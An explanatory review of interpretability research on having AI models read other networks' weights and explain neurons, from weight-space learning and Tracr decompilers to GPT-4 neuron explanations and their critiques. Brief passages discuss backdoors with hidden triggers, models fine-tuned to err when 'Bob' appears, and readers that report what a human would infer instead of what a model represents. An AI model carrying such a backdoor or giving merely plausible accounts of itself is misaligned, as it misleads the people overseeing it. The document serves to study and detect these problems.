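# Using large multimodal models to read neural network weights and to explain their own workings

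## The prediction, and the terms it needs

An artificial neural network is a program that turns input numbers into output numbers through many small steps of arithmetic. Its output for a given input depends on a long list of numbers called weights (or parameters), which are set by training. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) describes this process for language models. Researchers don't know how to choose good weights in advance, so they start with random ones. The network then predicts the next word of a text, trillions of times, and a separate algorithm slightly adjusts the weights after each attempt. The finished model can have billions or trillions of weights, and its developers can print out every one and still be unable to tell what the network has learned. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out, and one proposal within it is to have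 large AI models read the weights.

### A network with six weights

A very small network shows what there is to read. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden units (values computed on the way from input to output) and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

output = h1 + h2

ReLU is a function that leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero. The unit h1 multiplies the inputs by 1 and −1, the unit h2 multiplies them by −1 and 1, and the output multiplies each hidden unit by 1. So the whole network is six weights: 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1. (Most networks also add a constant, a bias, at each unit. Here the biases are zero.)

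For the input (3, 1), h1 computes 3 − 1 = 2 and outputs 2. h2 computes 1 − 3 = −2 and outputs 0. The network's output is 2 + 0 = 2. A run from input to output is called a forward pass, and the hidden units' values, here 2 and 0, are called activations. For the input (1, 3), the activations are 0 and 2, and the output is again 2. Activations depend on the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

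The network computes the size of the gap between two numbers. The six weights determine its output for every pair, including pairs nobody has tried. But the list 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1 doesn't show what the network is for. It could be part of a thermostat that compares two temperatures or a program that scores how far a guess is from the right answer. The person reading the weights even has to supply the phrase "absolute difference". The list would also be different if the two hidden units were in the other order, although the network would compute the same function.

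This is a small inconvenience with six weights, but *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) describes the same gap in a much larger network. Fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and after training it has millions of weights. Its makers have a complete description of the computation but still cannot explain how the network tells a cat from a dog.

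### What the prediction claims

The prediction has two parts, and either could fail without the other. The first is weight reading, in which a reader model receives the weights of another network, the target model, and answers questions in words about what that network computes. The second is self-explanation, in which the reader is also the target and describes the computation behind its own answers. A model could be good at reading other networks but unable to explain itself usefully, since it does not receive its own weights as input in an ordinary forward pass. It could also have privileged access, meaning that it can describe itself better than another model with the same outside information could describe it. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Morris and colleagues, 2025) presents self-explanation as "another path" to understanding language models, alongside the slow work of identifying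 what single neurons and circuits do.

Writers use "multimodal" in two senses, which causes some confusion here. Usually it describes a model that takes images as well as text. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) distinguishes using such models to explain other systems from studying their internals. *Large Multi-Modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-Modal Models* does both. It applies a sparse autoencoder to the image-and-text model LLaVA-NeXT-8B. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that tends to stand for one recognisable thing. Large multimodal models then describe the features in words.

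In the other sense, the extra kind of input is the network's internals, which take the place of pixels in an image model. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes language models trained to answer free-form questions about activations, which they receive as "an additional input modality alongside text". A weight reader built the same way would take in weights, and it would not need to have processed any images. In the reports of November 2026, a general-purpose model received weights as plain text, which required no new input channel.

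### Early statements

An early version, possibly the first, appears in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals from DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, dated 10 August 2016. It suggests extending image-captioning methods "to train a second deep network to generate explanations" of the first. The passage doesn't specify what the second network would take as input. A year later, Barratt (2017) came close to self-explanation in *InterpNET*, with an add-on that turns an image classifier's internal activations into a sentence about why the classifier chose a given species of bird.

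Near the end of their 2019 essay, Lillicrap and Kording speculated that humans may never be able to understand a network trained on a complex task, but that entities built by future AI technologies might. They proposed no method. The earliest explicit proposal to read weights appears to be *xRAI* (Bartelt, Marton and Stuckenschmidt, 2020). Its "interpretation network" takes the weights and biases of a trained network and outputs the function that the network was supposed to learn, in a form that converts directly into a formula. *xRAI* tested this on Boolean functions (rules built from AND, OR and NOT) and low-order polynomials. The interpretation network was built specifically to produce formulas, unlike a language model that answers questions.

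The forum post *Thoughts on self-inspecting neural networks* contains both parts of the prediction. It mentions the image generator DALL-E, so it dates from 2021 at the earliest. The post suggests exporting a network as an "image" with parameters for pixels (a metaphor, as the poster explained in a reply) and training a supervisory network on it, much as one trains an image recogniser. Feeding the result back into the larger system might let an AI describe its own "thinking" in human terms, including where in the network a given concept sits.

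In 2023 the idea appeared in more prominent forecasts. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, a note on the future of the field, gave "a significant chance" that AI-automated interpretability would be very important. Two weeks later Jacob Steinhardt's *What will GPT-2030 look like?* predicted that developers would train language models on unfamiliar kinds of data, including proteins, network traffic and low-level machine code, partly so that users could get explanations of them. His list does not include network weights, though the argument extends easily to them. By 2024 models that interpret other models had a name, "meta-models", and *Meta-Models* (2024) traces several strands of this work from 2020 on. The approach was still not routine in February 2026, when the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) listed meta-models that learn to interpret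 target models under future research.

### Why it might work, and the missing answer key

The most basic argument is that the weights and architecture together fully specify what a network does on any input, as Atkinson (2024) points out in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*. Since neural networks can approximate almost any function, he asks why researchers do not train one to map weights to interpretations. Activations, by contrast, cover only the inputs that someone has tried. This matters most for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Testers who never try the trigger may find nothing odd in the activations, but the mechanism must be in the weights. *Quick thoughts on meta-models for interpreting model weights* makes this case for a "weight oracle", a model that would answer questions about a network from its weights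 alone.

In small networks, at least, the weights contain enough information to work out what the network has learned. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) reports an experiment with networks trained on random Boolean formulas, each a set of AND clauses joined by OR. Using a simple procedure, the researchers found the most closely correlated columns of the first layer's weight matrix and inferred that the matching inputs belonged to the same clause. This recovered the whole formula from that layer alone, provided that the network had seen enough examples to learn the formula well. However, the researchers knew in advance what type of formula to look for, which nobody does with a language model.

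Training examples are also easy to make. A researcher can choose a function and then produce a network that computes it, so every set of weights comes with a correct label. Bartelt and colleagues trained their interpretation networks on such synthetic data. *Decompiling Tracr Transformers* uses a compiler called Tracr to convert short programs directly into weights for a transformer, the architecture behind language models, so the target networks need no training. The reader model then learns to translate the weights back into source code.

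Olah's own programme relies on people working upwards from small circuits, and he conceded that this might not be enough for large models. If AI improves exponentially, he wrote, interpretability may have to "hitch itself to the same exponential trend". This made him uneasy, because anyone who uses one AI to audit the safety of another has to trust the auditor. A reader model would also have trouble fitting a large model's weights into its input. *Quick thoughts on meta-models* gives the example of Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized language model with 8 billion weights and room for 131,072 tokens (word-pieces) of input. At one weight per token, 0.0016 per cent of its weights would fit in its input. Packing 4,096 weights into each token position raises that to 6.71 per cent.

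The serious objection, raised from the start, is that nobody knows the right labels for a large network trained on ordinary data, whereas the maker of a manufactured network does know them. One of the first replies to *Thoughts on self-inspecting neural networks* asked what the training data for the supervisory network would be. The author answered that it would be inputs, outputs and changes in parameters, but those record what a network did and contain no explanations for a reader to learn from. Atkinson points out that if researchers knew the truth about the property they cared about, they would not need a meta-model. He hopes, as do most people in this line of work, that a reader trained on networks with known answers will generalise to networks without them.

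Whether it will is an instance of eliciting latent knowledge, a problem Paul Christiano and colleagues posed in 2021. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises their central distinction. A "direct translator" reports what a model internally represents, and a "human simulator" reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence. The two give the same answers when the judge's evidence is good, so feedback in those cases cannot distinguish them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with an AI weather reporter. If the developers never observe whether the sun was shining, their feedback cannot directly reward honest answers about sunshine.

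Some evidence is hopeful. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeats an experiment on models fine-tuned (trained further on narrower data) to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. A linear probe, about the simplest kind of reader, learned to identify correct answers from activations in prompts without "Bob". Earlier work had shown that such a probe can still find the correct answer in prompts with "Bob", where the model's output was wrong. But the experimenters could check the result only because they had planted the errors.

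Lillicrap and Kording raise a different doubt, that a short true answer may not exist even with better labels. Three rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe without losing. Nobody has found a comparable set for Go, and attempts to compress networks trained on the ImageNet picture collection had mostly stalled at around 100,000 free parameters. Much of what such a network has learned consists of specific details about the world. A reader could describe parts of it correctly, or all of it loosely, and still be unable to fit the working model into a paragraph.

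### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation that took place, and plausible if a listener would find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. For example, the six-weight network gets from (3, 1) to 2 by subtracting the numbers in both directions and setting whichever result is negative to zero. The explanation that it subtracts the second number from the first is plausible and fits this case, but it predicts −2 for (1, 3), where the network gives 2. A better explanation is that the network subtracts the smaller number from the larger. This predicts every output correctly but is still unfaithful, because the network never identifies the larger number.

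Many measures of quality assess plausibility alone. Barratt reported a METEOR score of 37.9 for his bird explanations, against a previous best of 29.2. METEOR measures how closely a generated sentence resembles sentences that people wrote. A high score therefore shows that an explanation sounds like a person's, but not whether the classifier used the features mentioned. DARPA's announcement even suggested funding systems that watch a model from outside and "rationalize" plausible explanations of its reasoning.

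The danger remains when we look inside the network. Olah gives the example of an image model with a dog-head detector in one layer. The layer before it already contains detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog's head very well. A researcher who trains a probe on that earlier layer will therefore appear to find a dog-head detector, although the network does not form one until the next layer.

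### Four tests

Evidence for either part of the prediction is worth more the more of the following tests it passes.

A reader should succeed on target models it was not trained on. How much the new targets differ from the old ones matters a lot. Networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights are an easy case. Atkinson deliberately went beyond this by training his reader on networks that each recognised one class of image, then giving it networks that each recognised two.

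An explanation should help somebody predict what the target will do. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) scores explanations by this standard. People study examples of a model's behaviour, with or without explanations, then predict its outputs on new inputs. The score is the relative gain in accuracy from having the explanations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies a similar standard to language models, but uses an AI, Opus 4.8, as the predictor. Opus 4.8 receives a transcript and a claim about what the target would have done under changed conditions, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. It can make up to five queries to a tool that interprets the target's activations, and the test is whether the tool improves its estimates. The predictor may not alter the target's inputs or activations, because it could then nearly run the experiment whose result it is supposed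 to predict.

Intervention can separate the faithful account of the six-weight network from "larger minus smaller", which prediction alone cannot do because both accounts get every output right. If an experimenter holds h2 at zero, the network still gives 2 for (3, 1) but gives 0 for (1, 3). The faithful account implies this result, while "larger minus smaller" gives no reason to expect it. Interventions can also test self-descriptions. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, researchers teach a model a new word for a concept found in data, ask the model to define the word in English, and replace the word with the definition to see whether it produces the same behaviour.

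The last test is a control in which the true answer differs from the familiar one. Changing the sixth weight from 1 to −1 makes the output h1 − h2, which equals x1 − x2. The layout looks almost the same, so a reader that has seen the textbook version many times may well answer "absolute difference" again. That answer would be prior-driven, meaning based on what is usual or famous rather than on the evidence supplied. Atkinson used a related control on his own reader. He shuffled the neurons of his target networks without moving their weights to match, which destroys a network's function but leaves the overall statistics of its weights close to the original. If a reader still names the original class with the same success, it is relying on those statistics, and its earlier correct answers are not evidence that it had worked out what the network does.

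## 2020 to 2024: predicting a network's properties from its weights

In February 2020 two research groups independently published the same idea. Each trained thousands of small networks, recorded a simple fact about each one, such as its accuracy, and trained a second model to predict that fact from the weights alone. Recording these facts gave the researchers a correct answer for every example. The approach later became known as weight-space learning. If each weight is one coordinate, a trained network is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a large collection of networks (a "model zoo") is a set of points from which another model can learn.

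### Accuracy from 4,970 weights

In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) trained about 120,000 networks to classify images, 30,000 on each of four collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). All were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, and all had the same layout with 4,970 weights. They differed in their training settings, such as the size of each adjustment to the weights. The team then trained models to predict a network's accuracy from its weights, using half of the networks for training and the rest for testing.

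The best predictor used summary statistics instead of the individual weights. For each of the four layers, the researchers calculated the mean, the variance and five percentiles, separately for the ordinary weights and the biases. A model made of decision trees used the resulting 56 numbers per network to predict test accuracy with an R² between 0.984 and 0.993, depending on the image dataset. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.) Using all 4,970 weights gave slightly worse results, from 0.970 to 0.989.

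These scores are very high partly because the networks differed so much. Many had learned nothing and performed at about chance, and spotting such a network is much easier than ranking two good ones. Among the CIFAR-10 networks trained with two of the three optimisers (the algorithms that adjust the weights), the largest bias in the final layer alone perfectly separated the failures from the successes.

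The predictors also worked on unfamiliar networks, though less well. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, with 1 for the same order and 0 for a random one. A predictor trained on networks from one image collection ranked those from another by accuracy with a tau between 0.60 and 0.80. On much larger networks of a different design, tau fell to between 0.28 and 0.59. So some signs of good training are common to many networks. But an accuracy score doesn't show which features of an image a network detects.

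### The traces that training leaves

The other group tried to recover how each network had been trained. In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) trained 16,000 convolutional networks with roughly 20,000 to 390,000 weights each, and saved every network at 20 points during training. They randomly chose settings such as the image collection, the optimiser and the method for choosing the starting weights. On networks that shared one layout, their classifiers recovered five of six settings fairly accurately, all except batch size, the number of examples a network processes between adjustments. Classifiers given only 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5 per cent of an average network, could still infer a good deal about the settings.

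The image collection used for training is the setting closest to what a network has learned, but a simple linear classifier identified it mostly from how sharply neighbouring weights differed in the first layer's filters. Those filters detect edges, which differ between kinds of picture. A classifier can therefore recognise a network trained on digits without finding anything about how that network tells a 3 from an 8.

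Both groups needed a new predictor for each property. Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth (2021), in *Hyper-Representations*, instead trained a model without labels to compress each network's weights into a short vector. The model had to rebuild the weights from the vector, and to give similar vectors to altered copies of the same network and dissimilar vectors to different networks. The researchers used eleven zoos. The smallest networks had 100 weights and classified 4-by-4-pixel pictures of Tetris shapes, and the largest were those from Unterthiner and colleagues.

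On those larger networks, a linear model predicted accuracy from the learned vectors with an R² of 0.91 to 0.96, against 0.79 to 0.83 from weight statistics. This difference overstates the advance, because Unterthiner and colleagues had already made better predictions from similar statistics by using decision trees, though the scores are not strictly comparable because Schürholt's team included networks saved partway through training. The learned vectors made information about accuracy easier to extract, but the results do not establish that they contained more of it than the statistics did. The vectors also transferred poorly across image collections for predicting the gap between training and test accuracy, with tau ranging from about −0.04 to 0.39.

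### Permutation symmetry

Schürholt and colleagues made the altered copies mainly by using permutation symmetry, a property that complicates every attempt to read weights. Take the six-weight network from the previous section, with weights 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1. If the two hidden units are swapped, and each keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights, the list becomes −1, 1, 1, −1, 1, 1. Four of the six weights have changed sign, but the network still computes the same function. For the input (3, 1), the activations are now 0 and 2 instead of 2 and 0, and the output is still 2.

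In general, let W1 and b1 be the incoming weights and biases of a hidden layer, W2 its outgoing weights, and P a matrix that reorders the units. Then

W2 ReLU(W1x + b1) = (W2Pᵀ) ReLU(PW1x + Pb1)

ReLU acts on each unit separately, so reordering the units before or after it gives the same result, and Pᵀ then undoes P. A layer with n units has n! such orderings, which is about 21 trillion for 16 units. The counts for different layers multiply, so the networks in the 2020 accuracy study, which have three layers of 16 filters, each have about 9 × 10³⁹ equivalent versions. A reader that has learned to recognise one version may fail on another.

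The 56 statistics avoid this problem, because a mean or a percentile doesn't depend on order. But they also discard information about which weights belong to which unit. The earlier variant that computes x1 − x2 has weights 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1. Swapping the incoming weights of its two units, but not the outgoing ones, changes the list to −1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, and the network then computes x2 − x1. For the input (3, 1), the original network gives 2 and the changed one gives −2. Yet each layer contains the same numbers in both networks, so all the statistics are identical and no reader that works from them could tell the two apart.

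The simplest remedy that keeps the wiring is to train the reader on reordered copies of each network. Making them takes almost no compute because it doesn't require training new networks. In Schürholt's experiments on the Tetris networks, without such copies, performance on unseen networks broke down after a few rounds of training. Atkinson made up to 400 copies of each network, and the share of cases in which his reader's top ten guesses included the right answer rose from 47 to 86.2 per cent. But 400 is a tiny fraction of the possible orderings, so the reader has to generalise to the rest.

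Another approach is to align the networks first. Git Re-Basin, a method described in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reorders the units of one network to match those of another. It has mainly been used to merge separately trained networks.

Researchers can also build the symmetry into the reader. Some designs do this by sharing the reader's weights so that reordering the target's units only reorders the reader's intermediate results. These designs are efficient, but Atkinson notes that most need careful redesign for each new type of target.

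Graph networks are more flexible. They treat the target as a diagram in which each unit is a node and each weight is a label on the line between two nodes. The six-weight network becomes five nodes (two inputs, two hidden units and the output) joined by six lines. The reader repeatedly updates its description of each node by combining information from the nodes connected to it, for instance by adding it up. A sum is the same in any order, so the order of the hidden units doesn't matter. Because the lines stay attached to the right nodes, the reader can still distinguish x1 − x2 from x2 − x1, as long as the inputs are labelled. But graph networks tend to be slow and use a lot of memory.

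Like reordering units, doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. Some graph networks account for this symmetry too.

### From a number to a program

Knowing which category of image a network recognises is more informative than knowing its accuracy. Atkinson took a small image network, reset the last 400,000 of its 1.2 million weights, and retrained it 60,000 times, each time to distinguish one of 1,000 categories from all the others. A second model, trained on reordered copies of these networks, identified the right category for 71.3 per cent of unseen networks from their weights.

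His two harder tests, described in the previous section, gave mixed results. When a network recognised two kinds of image, the reader's top two guesses included at least one of them 28.8 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent expected by chance, but included both only 1.4 per cent of the time. When he scrambled the neurons of one layer, the reader did worse but still much better than chance, and its accuracy fell further as he scrambled more layers, so it was apparently using both the wiring and the overall statistics.

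Even so, the reader could only choose from a fixed list of 1,000 answers. A program can describe far more, and the compiler Tracr can produce weights that match a given program. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. One RASP operation compares each position in a text with every position, including itself, and marks the pairs that meet a condition. Another counts the marks. Together they can count how often each letter of a word occurs, which gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 for "hello". Tracr turns the comparison into attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, and turns calculations at a single position into ordinary layers of units.

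Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, used Tracr to make about 533,000 pairs of programs and weights. To write each random program, their generator repeatedly picked an operation, chose suitable inputs from a pool of variables, and added the result to the pool. After a while it began removing variables once it had used them, until a single output remained. They kept only programs that compiled properly and had 5 to 12 lines. They then trained a decompiler to write out a program from its weight matrices, adapting the design of OpenAI's speech-to-text model Whisper.

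On 1,000 new programs, 91 per cent of the decompiler's outputs compiled and 73 per cent behaved the same as the original program, but only 26 per cent were identical to it. The differences often didn't affect behaviour. For example, one output replaced the absolute value of x with a function that turns negative numbers into zero, which gave the same result because x was a count and never negative. Two different programs may also compile to the same weights, in which case it is impossible to tell from the weights which one the programmer wrote.

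This was an advance on predicting a number, although the test programs came from the same random generator as the training programs. In a sample of 10,000 training programs, about 60 per cent gave the same outputs on 1,000 test inputs as at least one other program in the dataset. Many test programs therefore probably behaved the same way as a program in the training data.

*Inverse Tracr* (Baker, 2023), an earlier master's thesis on the same problem, also reported a figure of 73 per cent, but this was the highest share of individual program tokens that its model predicted correctly. If errors were independent, a model with that accuracy would get a whole 20-token program right about 0.2 per cent of the time.

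### Compiled networks and trained networks

There are reasons to doubt that a decompiler for Tracr would work on ordinary networks. Compiled weights are mostly zeros arranged in tidy patterns, while training produces dense weights with no obvious structure. Thurnherr and Riesen acknowledge this difference, and also that their decompiler has about a thousand times as many weights as the networks it reads. At that ratio, a language model with 8 billion weights would need a decompiler with 8 trillion. Even correct programs are hard to read, and the researchers say a person can take some minutes to work out what 5 to 12 lines of RASP do.

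Baker planned to move from compiled networks to ordinary ones in stages. Tracr gives each variable its own place in the vector that passes from layer to layer. Baker first compressed this vector so that variables had to share space, as they do in ordinary transformers. He then trained all the weights of a new network, starting from random values, so that each block imitated the matching block of the compiled network. The resulting network has trained weights and runs a known program. It is still not an ordinary network, as Baker points out, because the compiled model determines what each block must compute, while ordinary training only rewards the final answer.

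A more basic worry is that a trained network may not contain a short program at all. The best evidence on this comes from *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Bakalova, 2026), which studies small transformers trained in the normal way on simple tasks such as sorting. The method rewrites the transformer as a program in a dialect of RASP, without using a learned reader. The program is equivalent to the transformer, given a simplifying assumption about one component, but is enormous at first. The method then intervenes on parts of the program, removes those that don't matter, and replaces the remaining matrices with simple named operations where it can.

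For a network that finds the most frequent character in a string, two lines of the program remain. The first averages over all the characters, which in effect counts how often each one appears, and the second outputs the character with the highest count. The four programs that Bakalova presents in detail keep more than 90 per cent of the original networks' performance.

The method often worked on networks that could handle inputs longer than any in their training data, but it failed on networks of similar size that could not. So some trained networks do contain short programs that a learned decompiler could in principle find. Others may contain no such program. A decompiler trained only on compiled networks would have had no examples of this case, and would probably write a program anyway.

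*Learning Transformer Programs* restricts a transformer so that, after ordinary gradient training, an automatic procedure can convert it into readable code. The method doesn't work on existing networks that were trained without these restrictions.

### Adapters, and the field in 2026

Most people who adapt a large language model today avoid retraining all of it, often by training an adapter. The usual type, LoRA, stores the change to each weight matrix as the product of two much thinner matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 LoRA adapter stores 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Adapters are good inputs for a weight reader because they are small and contain only what fine-tuning changed. Adapters for the same base model also share its ordering of units, so the permutation problem mostly disappears. They have a different symmetry, though, because doubling one thin matrix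 and halving the other leaves their product the same.

*Imprint Reader* (Chen, Lin and Shao, 2026) cites two examples of predicting an adapter's properties from its weights. Putterman and colleagues (2024) classified the task an adapter was trained for, and Han and colleagues, in a 2026 paper separate from the survey, predicted which capabilities an adapter would add. But Chen and colleagues describe the outputs of weight-space methods as "coarse attributes". That seems fair, because knowing that an adapter was trained on medical questions is useful but doesn't reveal that it also gives bad advice about one particular drug. In related work, researchers train detectors to flag backdoored networks from their weights, and since 2025 several groups have tried to produce full-sentence descriptions of fine-tuning changes.

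Size remains an obstacle. Atkinson observed in 2024 that every project so far had used a medium-sized reader on a small or tiny target, and that nobody knew whether a reader could work on a target larger than itself. Readers also need a lot of training data. In one of his experiments, each target was a network of 5,000 weights that had learned one of two text patterns, and the reader needed more than 100,000 of these networks to tell the two kinds apart well. The 2026 survey by Han and colleagues still lists scaling to large models among the open questions. *Weight Space Learning*, a 2026 invited talk at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, presented permutation symmetry as a continuing challenge and outlined a route to a "foundation model for neural networks" that would learn from the models people share publicly.

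Much of the field's interest has meanwhile moved from reading weights to generating them. *Position*, a paper at the same conference, argues that researchers should treat saved networks, or checkpoints, as a kind of data, like text or images. It mainly proposes generating weights on demand instead of training a new model for each task, and reports that generated weights often match fine-tuning with far less computation. Success would show that weights have a structure that a model can learn, but a generator can produce a working network without showing how that network works.

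## 2022 to 2026: models that describe the parts of other models

Weight readers had produced accuracies, categories and short programs, but not descriptions in ordinary English. To get those, researchers mostly ran the target model on many inputs, noted which ones made a particular neuron (a single hidden unit) respond strongly, and had a second model describe what those inputs had in common. This is much easier than reading weights, because the second model only has to describe some pictures or passages of text. But those examples don't show why the neuron responded, or how the target model uses the response.

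### Captions for image neurons

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, which describes neurons in image models. For each neuron, MILAN finds the 15 images that activate it most and marks the regions where it was active. A captioning model then describes what the regions have in common. Existing caption datasets describe whole scenes, so the team trained the captioning model on new descriptions of such regions. Three people described the regions for each of about 20,000 neurons in seven models.

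A captioner alone may prefer phrases that fit almost any neuron. To counter this, MILAN looks for the description d with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

Here E is the set of image regions, p(d | E) is the estimated probability that a person would describe them as d, p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any neuron at all, and λ is 0.2. In an invented example, "animals" has a probability of 0.10 for these regions and 0.05 in general, while "grass near animals" has 0.04 and 0.0001. The captioner alone would choose "animals", but the formula selects the more specific "grass near animals" because it scores −1.38, compared with −1.70 for "animals".

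The researchers tested MILAN on networks whose neurons it had not seen in training. Its BERTScore, which measures how close a description is in meaning to people's descriptions, was between 0.31 and 0.38. NetDissect, an older method that picks from a fixed list of concepts, scored 0.21 to 0.25. The researchers call these comparisons a sanity check. MILAN sometimes failed on unfamiliar things, and once described brass instruments as noodle dishes. In a more practical test, the researchers took an image classifier that had wrongly learned to associate written text with certain categories, and made it more robust by deleting neurons that MILAN had described as sensitive to text. *CoSy* (2024) points out that MILAN's need for its own human-labelled collection limits its use on other tasks. Later methods used general-purpose models, which need no such collection.

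### Explain, simulate, score

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older language model. GPT-4 receives passages in which a neuron responded strongly, together with the neuron's activation at each token, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. Another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, receives the explanation and some text without the activations, and predicts the activation at each token. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and about 0 if they are unrelated.

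For example, suppose that the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001" and the test text is "She left Paris in 2000."

| Token | She | left | Paris | in | 2000 | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.99, although the simulator missed the weak response to "Paris". If the test also includes "He left Rome in 2001.", the correlation over both sentences falls to 0.65, because the simulator predicts 10 for "2001", while the neuron gives 1 for "Rome" and 0 for every other token. The explanation hasn't changed, so the score depends heavily on which texts are in the test.

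OpenAI's announcement of the same title covers all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Over 1,000 had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4's explanations were also worse than people's. According to Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), the average score in layer 10 was 0.147. OpenAI's team raised this to 0.718 by searching for directions that combine several neurons, which suggests that the low scores were partly due to explaining neurons individually. However, the team chose these directions using the same score it then reported.

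OpenAI also acknowledged that the method describes only what a neuron responds to. For example, the description "responds to full stops" would fit both a neuron that signals that the next word needs a capital letter and one that helps to count sentences.

### High scores for wrong explanations

Four months later, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) published the most detailed criticism, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They tested 300 neurons, chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 that they counted with scores of at least 0.8. For each neuron, they had a language model write sentences containing words that fit the explanation, and checked whether the neuron responded. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron, and checked whether the explanation covered them.

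The neurons responded in 64 per cent of the cases where their explanations predicted a response, and the explanations covered only 50 per cent of the cases where the neurons did respond. One neuron, explained as "years, specifically four-digit years", responded to 1959 but not to 2003, and also responded to part of a sentence about revamping a website. Within this group, explanations that GPT-4 scored higher were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1).

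Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a similar neuron, which responds only to "2000" but is again explained as "the years 2000 and 2001". The original method scored each explanation on ten passages, five that excited the neuron most and five chosen at random. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", there is about a 0.5 per cent chance that any of the five random ones will. The explanation therefore nearly always gets a perfect score, even though half of what it predicts is wrong. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, also found that this kind of scoring favours explanations that cover most of a neuron's responses, even if they cover much else.

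Huang and colleagues also tested whether neurons have the causal effects their explanations imply. If a group of neurons represents years, changing their activations should change the model's output about years. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", but replaced the neurons' activations with those from "The year after 2000 is". If the neurons represent the year, the model should now output 2001. In most of the tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Those explained as responding to numbers had more effect than random ones, but much less than neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

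This last result counts against single neurons as much as against GPT-4's explanations, since no wording could have given the neurons an effect they lacked. Huang and colleagues accept this, and also doubt that English is precise enough. More than 30 per cent of the explanations contain the phrase "related to". "Mentions of pizza and related food items", for instance, could cover all Italian food or just pizza toppings. Huang and colleagues suggest using a programming language instead, as the decompilers for Tracr networks do, though only for very small networks.

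### Features, and their effects on the output

Sparse autoencoders provided features that were better units to describe than neurons. *Large Multi-Modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-Modal Models*, presented at the ICCV conference in 2025, uses a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features on the 25th layer of LLaVA-NeXT-8B. For each feature, the researchers found the five of 46,684 images that activated it most and blacked out everything except the most active patches. LLaVA-OV-72B, a model about nine times as large, then described what the visible patches had in common or reported that it could not.

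To check the descriptions, the researchers shortened each one to a phrase such as "train tracks" and had an image-segmentation model outline that thing in the pictures. They scored each description by dividing the overlap between the outline and the feature's active region by the total area the two covered. The average for 5,000 features was 0.20, compared with 0.005 for randomly chosen images. Two regions of equal size score 0.20 when a third of each overlaps. Materials scored highest, at 0.39, and colours lowest, at 0.10. The descriptions' CLIP score, which measures how well a text matches an image, was 23.6, against 18.2 for random images. Human experts judged 75 per cent of 60 sampled descriptions correct, while GPT-4o approved 89 per cent of a larger sample.

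These are good results for an automatic method, but the overlap and CLIP scores were computed on the same images used to write the descriptions, the five that activated each feature most. As with the OpenAI scores, a description could be far too broad and still score well. The researchers also tested some features by intervention. LLaVA normally answered that it had no emotions when asked how it felt on seeing a joyful picture. When they held a feature described as happiness at a high value, the model expressed happiness. So this feature affects the output roughly as its description suggests, but a few chosen cases don't show how often that is true of other features.

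Bills and colleagues had also proposed a score based on intervention, which replaces a neuron's real activations with the simulator's predictions and measures how much the target model's output changes. This score took a lot of compute, as Atkinson and Feucht note, so the team mostly used the correlation. Later researchers used effects on the output to write the descriptions themselves. A 2025 method by Gur-Arieh and colleagues considers both the inputs that activate a feature and the words the feature makes the model more likely to produce.

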